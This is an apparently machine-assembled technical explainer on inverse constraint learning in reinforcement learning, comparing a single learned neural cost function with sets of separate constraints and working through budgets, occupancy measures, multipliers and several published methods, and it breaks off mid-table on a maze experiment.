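# Learned safety constraints: one complex cost function or many simple rules

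## How safety constraints are learned from examples

Inverse constraint learning is a branch of machine learning that infers safety rules from recorded behaviour. An engineer collects recordings of an agent, such as a driver or a robot controlled by a person, that does its job well and breaks no rule. An algorithm then looks for rules that would explain what the agent did and what it avoided. The approach suits rules that people follow without stating them. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a friend who makes toast or washes the dishes in someone else's kitchen. The friend knows not to break the plates, and the host would never think to mention it. A household robot needs the same rule, but its owner can easily forget to specify it.

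A system can learn either one function, usually a neural network, that covers every rule at once, or several separate limits. Both approaches use the same mathematics, which comes from reinforcement learning.

### Reward, cost and budget

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect a high score. At each moment the agent is in a *state* (for a car, its position, its speed and the gaps to other cars) and takes an *action*, such as braking. A *reward* function gives each state and action a number according to how well they serve the task. A *policy* specifies an action for every state, or a probability for each possible action in that state. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for somewhat less. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next together make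 up a *Markov decision process*. A *demonstration* is a recorded run through such a process by an agent, called the *expert*, that the engineer assumes follows the safety rules.

The simplest way to add safety is to subtract points for accidents. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a penalty of −100 for a collision and points out that an agent may still choose to collide, if it expects enough reward elsewhere or if the designer got the size of the penalty wrong. The usual alternative is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which keeps safety in separate accounts. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it (leaving out a term that rewards randomness), the agent looks for the policy π that solves

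$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

Here r is the reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Each *cost function* c_i gives every state and action a number for how much it counts against constraint i. The *budget* ε_i is the highest expected total cost that constraint i allows. A policy has to stay within every budget, even if exceeding one would earn more reward.

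Giving each safety rule its own budget lets a designer loosen one rule without loosening the others. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a simulated car has one budget for hazards, another for touching vases and a third for the speed at which vases move. Relaxing only the hazard budget raised the hazard cost from 2.66 to 5.89, and relaxing only the vase-speed budget raised the vase-speed cost from 1.67 to 5.16. Relaxing the vase-contact budget made almost no difference (0.34 against 0.38), because the car rarely touched a vase anyway.

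The size of a constraint's budget determines whether it must hold on every run or only on average. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". As a *hard constraint*, the rule must hold on every run. This can be expressed by assigning a cost only to energy beyond the third unit and setting the budget to zero. Since costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if no run breaks the rule. As a *soft constraint*, with a positive budget, the rule limits average energy use, so some runs may use four units if others use two.

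Neither hard nor soft constraints suit every problem. Gaurav and colleagues note that where chance plays a part, an agent can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero, so a hard constraint may be impossible to satisfy. But a soft constraint allows a very costly event if it is rare enough. For robots, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that a budget on expected cost cannot certify any individual action as safe. A limit on the average may be acceptable for energy use but much less so for collisions.

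### The inference loop

In the methods described so far, the designer knows the costs and looks for a policy. Inverse constraint learning instead infers unknown costs from expert demonstrations. Researchers usually assume the reward is known, because a demonstration alone does not show whether the expert took a longer route to obey a rule or because it preferred that route.

When the reward is known, the paths an expert avoids give information about the constraints. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, reason that if an expert's path is the best one the rules permit, then every better-scoring path that was physically possible must break some rule. They also allow for experts who fall short of the best by a known margin. The inference gets weaker as this margin grows, because an expert may also miss better paths through lack of skill.

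Most later methods build this reasoning into a loop:

1. Find the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraints. In the first round there are none.
2. Compare how often that policy visits each state and action (its *occupancy measure*) with how often the expert does.
3. Raise the cost where the policy goes and the expert does not, while keeping the expert's own total cost within the budget.
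4. Repeat until the policy behaves like the expert.

Liu and colleagues show the loop on a grid, where an agent looks for the shortest path to a goal and the expert takes a detour. The first policy heads straight for the goal. The algorithm forbids the stretch of that path that the expert never entered, and the second policy takes a different shortcut. The algorithm forbids that too, and after a few rounds the only good path left is the expert's.

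Kim and colleagues describe the same procedure as a game between two players. One picks a policy. The other picks, from some class of candidate cost functions, the one that makes the policy look worst next to the expert, which means the c that maximises

$$J(\pi,c) - J(\pi_E,c),$$

where J is the expected total cost of a policy and π_E is the expert's policy. In practice the second player averages this difference over all the policies found so far and adds a term that stops c from swinging wildly between rounds. The first player's move is itself a loop: train on the reward minus λ times the cost, raise the weight λ if the policy is over budget, lower it if there is room to spare, and train again. The whole method therefore nests one optimisation inside another inside a third, and it is slow.

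Kim and colleagues prove that if the true constraint lies in the candidate class, the algorithm finds at least one cost function that yields a policy with two properties. The policy earns at least as much reward as the expert, and its excess violation of the true constraint shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. This guarantee covers only behaviour on the demonstrated task, so the algorithm may not have found the true rule. With too few demonstrations, it can learn an *over-conservative constraint*, which forbids safe behaviour merely because nobody demonstrated it.

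### Why learn a constraint and not a penalty

The main argument for learning safety constraints separately, rather than inferring a single reward function that includes safety penalties, is that the same rule should serve many tasks. In an example from Chou and colleagues, a car must keep clear of the scene of an accident wherever it is going.

Liu and colleagues use a small calculation to show how a penalty learned in one task can fail in another. Suppose the shortest route passes through a forbidden place and earns 10, while the next shortest avoids it and earns 9. The expert always takes the second. A learner can explain this by forbidding the place or by giving it a penalty of, say, 1.5, which lowers the shortest route's reward to 8.5. Both explanations reproduce the expert's behavior exactly. If the task changes so that the safe route earns only 8, the learner with the penalty goes through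 the forbidden place, because 8.5 is more than 8, while the learner with the constraint still avoids it.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove two more general results. The first is that in some constrained problems, every reward function one could infer from the expert also has unsafe optimal policies. For example, suppose a budget allows a risky shortcut on half of all trips, and the best policy takes it half the time. A reward function can make that mixture optimal only by making the shortcut and the safe road equally good, but then taking the shortcut on every trip, which exceeds the budget, is also optimal. The example needs a positive budget, because under a hard constraint one can delete the forbidden actions and be left with an ordinary decision process. The second result is that there may be no single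 penalty that explains two experts who share constraints but pursue different rewards.

These results weaken the case for penalties less than they first appear to. Kim and colleagues reply that the second result does not apply to their method, because it gives the learned cost a different weight in each task. Hugessen et al. (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the constrained inner loop, infer a reward correction in the ordinary way, and do as well as or better than earlier constraint methods on a set of simulated control tasks. A related project page, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, describes the two problems as equivalent for a broad class of constraint functions. The case for explicit constraints therefore looks weak if the aim is only to reproduce an expert on the task it demonstrated. The case rests on reusing constraints when the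 reward changes, because the right weight for a penalty changes with the reward, while a budget can stay the same.

Learned constraints partly reflect the task they were learned from, which limits their reuse. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) reports that constraints learned on one simulated task, Goal, were too lenient for another, Push, and led to more violations, while those learned on Push were too strict for Goal and reduced the agent's reward. Some quantities are also better described by a penalty than by a constraint. *Position* (2025), which favours constraints over fixed penalties, acknowledges that this is true of anything a designer wants to discourage or trade off but would not call non-negotiable.

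### Where the field came from

Inferring the aims behind behaviour is a much older idea than its use for safety. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) traces it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 which objective a given control law optimises. In 2000 Ng and Russell asked the same question about Markov decision processes and called the problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. They and later researchers inferred rewards, and found that infinitely many rewards fit any behaviour. For example, every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere.

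A few robotics papers had inferred constraints earlier, but work on the general problem increased around 2018, when Chou and colleagues asked how to infer a constraint shared across tasks. Scobee and Sastry then ranked candidate constraints by how much more probable each one makes the demonstrations. More recent work relaxes the assumptions. For example, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts experts into groups with different, unknown preferences while inferring the hard constraints they all share.

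*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes two lines of research. The first, from control engineering, needs few demonstrations but typically requires the equations of motion and a constraint whose formula is known except for some numbers. The second, from reinforcement learning, can handle unknown dynamics and constraints represented by neural networks, but it often needs a great deal of exploration, during which the agent may break the rules it is trying to learn.

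### How many constraints, and in what form

That division suggests a choice of form, which is easy to confuse with a choice of number. The choice of number is between one cost function that covers all the safety rules (a *single cost function*) and several separately stated constraints that must all hold (a *constraint set*). The choice of form is about whether a person can read what the algorithm learned. All four combinations exist, though people tend to picture either one opaque network or a list of readable rules.

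Gaurav and colleagues learn a single constraint with a neural network that takes in a state and action and returns a cost. They test it on synthetic problems, simulated robots and real highway driving. They fix the budget, or limit on total cost, beforehand. This doesn't restrict which constraints they can learn, because doubling both the cost and the budget leaves the constraint unchanged.

A single constraint can also be readable. Scobee and Sastry imagine a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h, and a road where no car may exceed 100 km/h. The constraint is one threshold on one measured quantity. If a particular car's engine also cannot accelerate faster than 4 m/s², where the model allowed 12, that adds a second readable constraint. Their algorithm can keep adding forbidden states, actions and features in this way.

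However, a learned constraint can be only partly readable. Lindner and colleagues also learn several constraints, each a linear inequality over features of the driving. From examples of drivers turning left and drivers turning right, they infer limits that a car can obey when going straight on. Each inequality is easy to read as arithmetic, but it may not correspond to any rule a driving instructor would recognise, because the number of inequalities need not match the number of true rules.

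The clearest case of using several neural constraints comes from language models. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains 14 separate networks, one for each category of harmful content, to judge a model's internal activity while it writes. The networks learn from texts labelled safe or unsafe, not from demonstrations, so the method does not use the inference loop. The activity counts as safe only if all 14 networks pass it, and otherwise the method nudges it back towards the safe region. On a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, 22.77% of outputs were harmful without the method, compared with an average of 4.74% with a single network and 0.86% with all 14. An engineer can see which category's network gave a failing score, which one combined network would not show, but cannot tell from the weights why it gave that score.

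The form of a learned constraint often depends on what the designer already knows. Zhang and colleagues use an exact solver to recover the missing numbers when they know the constraint's formula, and train a network when they do not. Kim and colleagues run the same loop with either a restricted class of functions or deep networks. The restricted class recovers the true constraint on some tasks, while deep networks still match the expert's safety and performance but give a result that is harder to interpret. The number of constraints can also change. Before using their 14 networks, Tran and colleagues combine them into one smooth function, so that a passing score on it implies a passing score on all 14.

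## When several constraints can be merged into one

Whether several constraints can be merged into one without changing what they forbid depends mainly on their budgets. Hard constraints, which have a budget of zero, can be merged exactly, but soft constraints usually can't, however flexible the function that replaces them.

### Hard constraints

Suppose a delivery robot must never enter a flower bed and never bump into a person. Each rule has its own cost function, which is zero for acceptable behaviour and positive otherwise, and each has a budget of zero. An engineer can replace the two rules, or any number n of them, with their sum:

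$$c(s,a) = c_1(s,a) + c_2(s,a) + \dots + c_n(s,a), \qquad \text{budget } 0.$$

None of the costs can be negative, so their sum is zero only where every cost is zero. A policy therefore meets the merged constraint exactly when it meets all the original ones. Taking the largest cost instead of the sum works for the same reason. Any weighted sum with positive weights also works, so nobody has to decide how bad trampling flowers is compared with a collision.

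A single learned function is often enough to represent several constraints. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that real settings often contain several implicit constraints, and it learns one cost function to stand for all of them. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) states the problem with several constraint functions but also describes an alternative, a single function φ that gives the probability that an action is safe in a given state. Liu and colleagues explain that multiplying such a function's values over all the steps scores a whole run, and that the matching cost is minus the sum of the logarithms of φ. Rules can be combined in the same way, because multiplying their φ values adds their costs.

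Merging constraints loses the record of which rule the agent broke. An engineer who sees a positive merged cost can't tell whether the robot is in the flower bed or has hit someone. If the owner later digs up the flower bed and wants the robot to cross it, she can delete the flower-bed rule from a set of separate constraints, but with a merged function she would first have to work out which part of the cost came from the flowers.

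The argument holds only if the budget is zero and no cost is negative. Kim and colleagues allow costs between −1 and 1, so an agent can offset positive costs with negative ones, and a zero budget alone does not make a constraint hard. Any soft constraint can be rewritten to have a budget of zero by subtracting the allowance from the cost of each step. "Do this at most 30% of the time" becomes a cost of 0.7 when the agent does it and −0.3 when it does not. If an engineer adds up several costs of this kind, unused allowance under one rule can cancel out a breach of another.

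### Occupancy measures

To see when soft constraints merge, it helps to describe a policy by how it spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy π gives each state and action the number

$$\nu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a \mid \pi),$$

where γ is the discount factor and P is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. This is the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

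Expected cost is easy to compute from these shares. One multiplies each share by the cost of that state and action, and adds up the results. A constraint with cost function c_i and budget ε_i then becomes

$$\sum_{s,a}\nu_\pi(s,a)\,c_i(s,a) \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_i.$$

This is one linear inequality in ν, so the policies that satisfy it form a *half-space*, everything on one side of a flat boundary. That remains true even if c_i is a huge neural network, because the network only supplies the numbers that multiply the shares.

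Not every set of shares is achievable, since an agent cannot spend time in a state it never reaches. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works out which sets are achievable for problems with finitely many states and actions. The shares must not be negative, and the time spent in each state must match how often the agent starts or arrives there. These conditions are also linear, so the achievable occupancy measures form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides, such as a polygon. Every point in it belongs to some policy, which can be found by dividing each action's share by the total share of its state. Each constraint then makes one more flat cut through the polytope.

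This geometry implies that any mixture of safe policies is safe, and Lindner and colleagues build their method on this fact. Suppose an agent tosses a coin before each run to choose which of two safe policies to follow throughout. Its expected cost is the average of the two policies' expected costs, so if both are within the budget, the average is too.

If there is only one constraint, the same reasoning works for unsafe policies. When two policies are both over budget, so is every mixture of them. With two or more constraints, a mixture of two unsafe policies can be safe, because each policy may violate a different constraint.

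### An example with three actions

Suppose a problem has one state and three actions, a1, a2 and a3. A policy is then the share of the time the agent takes each action, and the three shares add up to 1. One rule limits a1 to 30% of the time, and a second rule sets the same limit for a2.

No single cost function with a single budget can reproduce the rules about a1 and a2. The mix (0.31, 0, 0.69) breaks the rule about a1, and (0, 0.31, 0.69) breaks the rule about a2, so both would need to have costs above the budget. Their midpoint, (0.155, 0.155, 0.69), satisfies both rules, but its cost is the average of theirs, so it would also be over budget.

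This example requires a second budget rather than a larger network, because any cost function over one state and three actions is just three numbers.

The obvious attempt at a merger charges 1 for taking either a1 or a2. Its results depend on the budget:

| Mix (a1, a2, a3) | Two separate rules | "a1 or a2", budget 0.3 | "a1 or a2", budget 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
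| (0.155, 0.155, 0.69) | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| (0.31, 0, 0.69) | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| (0.6, 0, 0.4) | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

With a budget of 0.3, the merged constraint allows no violations, but it rules out half of the acceptable mixes (measured by area on a graph of a1 against a2). With a budget of 0.6, it allows every acceptable mix and an equal area of unacceptable ones. With a budget in between, it rules out some acceptable mixes and allows some unacceptable ones. At 0.45, for example, it forbids (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) but allows the agent to take a1 45% of the time.

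The size of the error depends on the budgets. If an engineer adds up n rules that each have a budget of ε and gives the sum a budget of nε, an agent can use the whole budget to break one rule, reaching up to n times that rule's limit. For two rules with budgets of 0.1% each, this may hardly matter. For fourteen rules with budgets of 1% each, it could allow one kind of violation 14% of the time.

Soft constraints can be merged if one of them implies all the others, as a 20% limit on an action implies a 30% limit on it. A hard constraint and a soft one generally cannot be merged exactly, but they can be merged approximately. If a2 is forbidden outright and a1 has a limit of 30%, a single cost function can assign a cost of 1 to a1 and 100 to a2, with a budget of 0.3. The agent can then take a2 at most 0.3% of the time.

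### Why a single task hides the problem

Constrained reinforcement learning seems to merge constraints all the time. Researchers call the adjustable weight λ, which the training loop puts on the cost, a *Lagrange multiplier*. With several constraints there is one multiplier for each, and the agent trains on

$$r(s,a) - \lambda_1 c_1(s,a) - \dots - \lambda_n c_n(s,a).$$

This is a single function, so it can look as though the right multipliers turn many constraints into one penalty.

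Suppose the three actions earn rewards of (1, 0.5, 0). The best mix within the rules is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which earns 0.45. A multiplier measures how much extra reward a slightly larger budget would bring. Shifting a little time from a3 to a1 gains 1 per unit of time, and shifting it to a2 gains 0.5, so the multipliers are (1, 0.5). Subtracting the penalties set by these multipliers leaves all three actions with a net reward of 0.

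The expert's mix is optimal under this net reward, but so is every other mix, including taking a1 all the time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same thing in a less artificial problem. An agent moves between three regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of the first two and is rewarded for time spent in the third region. If both multipliers are below 1, it spends half its time in the third region. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in the corresponding region for good. If both equal 1, all policies are equally good. No choice of multipliers singles out the right policy, which divides its time equally among the three regions.

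*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a general reason. An ordinary problem with one reward function always has a best policy that involves no randomness, but in a constrained problem, every best policy may need randomness. In the three-action example, the only non-random policy that satisfies both constraints is to take a3 every time, which earns nothing. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well on average, but if the opponent can adapt, only random play is safe.

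One could instead keep a budget and merge only the costs, using the multipliers as weights. The merged cost is then (1, 0.5, 0) and the merged budget is 0.45. On the demonstrated task, the expert stays within this budget and no policy within it earns more than the expert, so a learner given only this task cannot rule out the merged constraint. But the constraint also allows the policy (0.45, 0, 0.55), which earns the same 0.45 and breaks the limit on a1.

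The problem becomes obvious when the reward changes, say to (0.2, 1, 0) for the three actions. The best mix within the rules is still (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), but the old multipliers leave a net reward of (−0.8, 0.5, 0), so the agent takes a2 every time. The merged constraint with its budget of 0.45 does only a little better, because the agent's best choice is then to take a2 90% of the time, three times the limit. If the engineer keeps the two constraints separate, the training loop finds new multipliers, (0.2, 1), and the limits stay the same.

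Even the correct multipliers give the agent no reason to prefer a mix of policies that meets the requirements over one that doesn't. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by letting the multipliers keep changing while the agent acts. Each multiplier rises while the agent falls short of one requirement and drops once the agent catches up. The multipliers thus track the shortfalls, and the agent switches between policies in response. In a simulation with four regions that needed at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 test runs met all four requirements. Each requirement needs its own multiplier, so the method works only if the constraints are kept separate.

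### One penalty for several tasks

The same problem lies behind Lindner and colleagues' Proposition 2. Without further assumptions, two experts with shared constraints may have no common penalty function ĉ that makes the first expert's policy optimal when added to the first reward, r₁, and the second expert's policy optimal when added to the second reward, r₂.

The proof needs only one state and two actions. Each action has a limit of 50%, so the only acceptable policy is an even mix. Suppose the actions earn (1, 1) in one task and (0, 1) in the other. Without constraints, an even mix is optimal only if both actions have the same net reward. So ĉ must treat the actions alike in the first task and favour the first action by exactly 1 in the second, which no single function can do.

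This result rules out a fixed penalty, but not necessarily a single cost function. Kim and colleagues' reply that they rescale the learned cost for each task depends on this distinction. Rescaling solves the example in the proof if the second action has a cost of 1 and the multiplier is 0 in the task with equal rewards and 1 in the other.

However, the reply does not justify merging soft constraints. In the same example, a third task with rewards of (1, 0) would need a multiplier of −1 to make the two actions equal, but multipliers cannot be negative. An agent penalized only for the second action will therefore always take the first.

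In the three-action example, two tasks are enough to show that rescaling fails. For (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) to be optimal, the weighted cost has to cancel the differences in reward. Measured relative to a3, the cost of a1 must be twice the cost of a2 when the rewards are (1, 0.5, 0), but a fifth of it when the rewards are (0.2, 1, 0). Rescaling multiplies both costs by the same factor, so it cannot change their ratio.

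Kim and colleagues assume in their guarantees that the true constraint is a single function in the class they search. They also show that enough varied experts would identify this function completely, provided that all the experts' occupancy measures lie on the same flat boundary. If there are really two soft rules, some experts' occupancy measures will lie on one boundary and some on the other, and a single flat boundary may not fit them all.

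Lindner and colleagues also tested shared penalties in simulation. In grid worlds that limited how often an agent could visit certain cells, they gave one method the true reward for every demonstration and let it learn a single added penalty, the form that Proposition 2 describes. Neither this method nor two others based on inverse reinforcement learning learned safe policies. In a driving simulator, learned penalties usually prevented crashes, which lowered the reward anyway, but the cars broke speed limits and failed to keep safe distances when doing so earned more reward. Violations became much more frequent when the researchers reused a penalty with a new reward, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. The grid worlds used limits on averages, which theory predicts penalties will handle poorly, so those results are weaker evidence about rules that forbid something outright.

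These results matter most for methods that learn soft constraints with a single function. Gaurav and colleagues do this and list the restriction to one constraint as a limitation. They explain that many combinations of rewards and constraints could produce the same behaviour, so learning several constraints would require a way to choose among the combinations. That is a good reason to start with one constraint. But if experts are keeping two separate averages within limits, the method cannot represent both, however many demonstrations it receives.

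### What each form can represent

The form of the function matters a great deal when we ask which situations a constraint accepts, rather than which policies.

A facet is a single linear inequality over features. It can limit the features at one moment or, as in Lindner and colleagues' method, their discounted totals over a run. Several facets together always define a *convex* region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. This suits rules such as staying within a lane and below a speed limit, but not avoiding a puddle in the middle of a path. A robot may stand to the left or right of the puddle, but the point halfway between is in the water, so no set of facets over the robot's coordinates can describe the safe ground.

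One solution is to choose a better feature, such as the distance to the edge of the puddle, so that a single threshold is enough. Another is to cover the puddle with boxes, each defined by a range for every coordinate, and forbid every point inside any box. A few boxes can roughly describe an L-shaped puddle, and more boxes describe it better. A neural network can approximate almost any outline without anyone choosing boxes or features.

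However, a network's flexibility only affects how it scores individual situations. With a soft rule such as "be in the water at most 5% of the time", a network can draw a very complicated boundary around the puddle, but it still adds only one linear constraint on the occupancy measure. Limiting time in the puddle and time in the flower bed separately requires two cost functions and two budgets, whether or not either function is a network.

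Even a large set of constraints on expected cost cannot express some rules. A company might accept delivery robots that always keep left or robots that always keep right, but not an even mixture, because pedestrians could not predict which side a robot would take. Constraints on expected cost cannot rule out the mixture while allowing both policies, because if two policies each satisfy the constraints, every mixture of them does too.

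Rules about order pose a different problem. Whether an agent obeys "look both ways before crossing" depends on what it did earlier, but a cost function's input may include only the current state and action. Liu and colleagues mention one remedy, having a network score a whole run at once instead of adding up the costs of its steps. This can capture order, but it does not allow soft constraints to be merged, because the expected score is still an average over runs and the coin-toss argument still applies. The other remedy is to add memory to the state. If the state records whether the agent has looked, crossing without having looked becomes an ordinary forbidden action. Rules in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, can specify what the agent needs to remember.

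## Learning a single neural cost function

If every safety rule is a hard constraint, one cost function can represent all of them, and the remaining problem is to find it. Most methods use a neural network because an engineer then does not need to know how many rules there are or which measurements they depend on.

### The game between policy and constraint

Kim and colleagues start from a set F of candidate cost functions, such as all the functions a given network can compute. They look for the policy that solves

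$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi,r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi,c) \le J(\pi_E,c) \;\text{ for every } c \in F,$$

where J(π, r) is the policy's expected total reward. The policy should earn as much as it can without costing more than the expert under any candidate function. No algorithm can check every candidate, so theirs alternates between training a policy and choosing a cost function, as in the loop described earlier. In each round, the budget is the expert's own expected cost under the current function. The next function has to tell the expert apart from all the policies found so far. If it were chosen only against the latest policy, it could drop the cost of an earlier shortcut, and the next policy would go back to it. At the end, the algorithm keeps the cost function that does best on held-out data.

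When the cost function is a neural network, choosing it becomes an ordinary prediction problem. Kim and colleagues label every step in the learner's runs 1 and every step in the expert's runs −1, and train the network to predict the label. They also start each new policy by copying the expert, which saves training time, and loosen the budget by an amount that shrinks to zero. Without this slack, a badly wrong early cost function can give the expert such a low cost that the policy cannot learn anything within the budget.

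If F contained every possible cost function, the only acceptable policy would be one that visits each state and action exactly as often as the expert. Any policy that visited some state more often would fail under a function that penalizes only that state. The learner can therefore do more than copy the expert only if something restricts the candidate functions, such as a limit on their inputs or a penalty for forbidding too much.

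### What the guarantee covers

Written as a formula, the guarantee of Kim and colleagues is that in at least one round, the algorithm produces a cost function whose best policy π satisfies

$$J(\pi,c^*) - J(\pi_E,c^*) \le \bar\epsilon\,T \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,r) \ge J(\pi_E,r).$$

Here c* is the true cost function, T is the length of a run, and ε̄ is the average *regret*. Regret is the gap between how well the algorithm's chosen cost functions separated the learner from the expert and how well the best fixed cost function, chosen with hindsight, would have. With standard methods for choosing c, the average regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

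The reward result holds because the budget is chosen so that the expert's policy is always within it. The best policy within budget therefore earns at least as much as the expert's. For the safety result, suppose the learner's policies kept violating the true constraint, c*, more than the expert does. Then c* would separate them from the expert, but the functions the algorithm chose would not, because each policy stayed within the budget for its own round. The regret would then be large, which contradicts the choice of a method that keeps regret small.

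The proof requires that c* is among the candidates, that each round finds the best policy within the budget, and that the average of any two candidates is also a candidate. Neural networks of a fixed size do not meet the last condition. The bound is also relative to the expert, so if the expert sometimes breaks the rule, the learner may break it just as often.

A second theorem shows that, on average over new tasks drawn from the same source as the demonstrated ones, the learner is again nearly as safe as an expert and earns nearly as much reward. This guarantee requires fewer demonstrations than identifying the true constraint, which can take as many different experts as there are state-action pairs.

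### A maximum-entropy version

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar loop from a statistical model of the expert. It assumes that the expert chooses runs at random but favours those with high rewards. The probability of a run τ is proportional to exp(βr(τ)) if it breaks no constraint, and zero if it does, where β measures how close the expert is to optimal. The best constraint is the one that makes the demonstrations most probable.

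For example, suppose three routes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, β is 1, and the expert always takes the route with reward 2. With no constraint, the model gives that route a probability of 24%. Forbidding the best route raises this to 73%, and forbidding the worst one as well raises it to 100%. Maximising probability alone would therefore forbid the worst route too, although the expert had no reason to take it anyway. The log probability rises by 1.09 with the first prohibition but only 0.31 with the second, so a penalty of 0.5 for each forbidden route would keep the first and drop the second.

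Scobee and Sastry had used this model to build a list of forbidden states and actions, but with continuous states there are too many to try. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a network ζ, which gives each state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The score of a run, ζ(τ), is the product of the scores of its steps. To make the demonstrations more probable, training follows the gradient

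$$\underset{\text{expert runs}}{\text{average}}\; \nabla \log \zeta(\tau) \;-\; \underset{\text{learner runs}}{\text{average}}\; \nabla \log \zeta(\tau).$$

Each update thus raises the scores where the expert goes and lowers them where the current policy goes. To discourage forbidding too much, a penalty proportional to 1 − ζ(τ) applies to every run in the training data, both the expert's and the learner's. This pushes scores towards 1 unless the demonstrations justify lowering them.

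The method is meant for hard constraints, but the network's output never quite reaches 1, so every policy has some cost and a budget of zero would rule out all of them. Anwar and colleagues therefore use a very small positive budget. To save time, they update the network several times before training a new policy, and they correct for using runs from an older policy.

They tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, that move backwards more easily than forwards. A hidden rule forbade going more than three units back from the origin. Both robots performed as well as the expert when trained with the network. They also did so with a comparison method, which is based on the imitation technique GAIL and adds log ζ to the reward without using a budget. A plain classifier trained to distinguish the expert's runs from the learner's did much worse.

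The researchers transferred the constraints learned on Ant to two new robots, a simple point robot with a different reward and an Ant with two disabled legs. The two methods that had performed equally well now gave different results. Only the constraint from the method of Anwar and colleagues allowed expert-level performance. With the other two constraints, the robots broke no rules but earned less reward than a robot that had never learned any constraint. Both constraints were over-conservative, though the GAIL-based one had not shown this on the original task.

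The success on the point robot required some help from the designers. Most of the 113 numbers in Ant's state describe its own body, so the designers retrained the network using only the robot's position. This required knowing in advance that the rule concerned position.

### Soft constraints

Gaurav and colleagues adapt the loop to limits on averages. They fix a budget β and keep a list Π of the policies found so far. In each round, they choose the cost function that solves

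$$\max_c \; \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; J(\pi,c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_E,c) \le \beta.$$

This raises the cost of whichever policy on the list has the lowest, while keeping the expert within budget. They prove that if no other policy earns the same reward as the expert's, the procedure ends with a policy that produces the same runs as the expert. They explain that this happens because everything except the expert's behaviour is eventually assigned too high a cost. The theorem therefore guarantees good imitation, but a badly over-conservative constraint would also satisfy it.

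The exact procedure is hard to run, so in practice Gaurav and colleagues maximise the cost of a weighted mixture of the policies, which loses the guarantee. They also give less weight to runs that resemble the expert's, because otherwise, as the policy improves, the algorithm would raise and lower the cost of the same states at once. This reweighting helped only slightly.

The learned costs were nevertheless quite accurate in small problems. In two grid worlds and two versions of a cart-pole balancing task, their mean squared error against the true cost was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the method of Anwar and colleagues and 0.12 to 0.31 for a GAIL-based method. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that the method of Anwar and colleagues may need more careful tuning for each constraint. On recordings of real highway driving, where the true cost is unknown, Gaurav and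 colleagues' network gave high costs to fewer of the speeds and gaps in the expert data than the other two methods did.

### Two simple limits and a maze

Kim and colleagues tested whether their loop can recover the rule itself, as well as safe behaviour. In one experiment, they gave an Ant robot a speed limit of 0.75. In another, they gave it a boundary it must not cross, 0.5x − y ≤ 0, where x and y are its coordinates. They picked the relevant input by hand and allowed only linear functions of it. From 20 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered both rules almost exactly. The error in the speed limit fell from 0.249 after one round to 0.006 after ten, and the error in the boundary fell from 0.052 to 0.000.

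For comparison, they adapted the method of Chou and colleagues, which estimates the constraint only once, and got errors of 0.246 and 0.311. These errors are weak evidence about the original method, because they had to replace its search procedure, which did not work on runs of a thousand steps. When they added noise to the expert's actions, their own algorithm no longer recovered the rule exactly, but it still found a policy that was as safe as the expert and earned more reward.

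The third experiment used a deep network and a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall counted as a violation. There were ten tasks, each with a different goal on the right-hand side, and expert demonstrations for all of them. To see what a network had learned, Kim and colleagues averaged its output over many points in each cell of a ten-by-ten grid and marked the cell as wall if the average was high enough. They compared several ways of using the demonstrations:

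| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| One network, one task | Extra walls that block more than half of the tasks |
| Ten networks, one per task, averaged | Does not recover the maze |
| Ten networks, one per task, taking the highest cost | Does not recover the maze |
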